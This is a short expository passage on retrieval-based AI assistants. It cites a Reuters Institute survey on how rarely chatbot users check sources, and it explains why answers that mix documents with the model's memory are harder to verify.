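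Few readers would notice if an assistant mixed memory into an answer based on documents, because few check the sources. *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, in The Decoder, reports a Reuters Institute survey finding that only 4% of people in 27 markets always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. Yet 44% of those who use chatbots for news trust the news they get. Most of the benefit of traceable answers therefore depends on a smaller group, such as editors, auditors and fact-checkers, who look up the sources and report mistakes.

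Mixing documents with memory makes answers harder to check. In a context-only system, a claim the documents don't support is an error by definition, so software can flag it without knowing whether it is true. In a general assistant, the same claim may be a legitimate and useful addition from memory. If an answer described Davis as a school superintendent and no supplied page did, a checker couldn't reject the answer for that reason alone, and someone would have to find out what jobs he had held.
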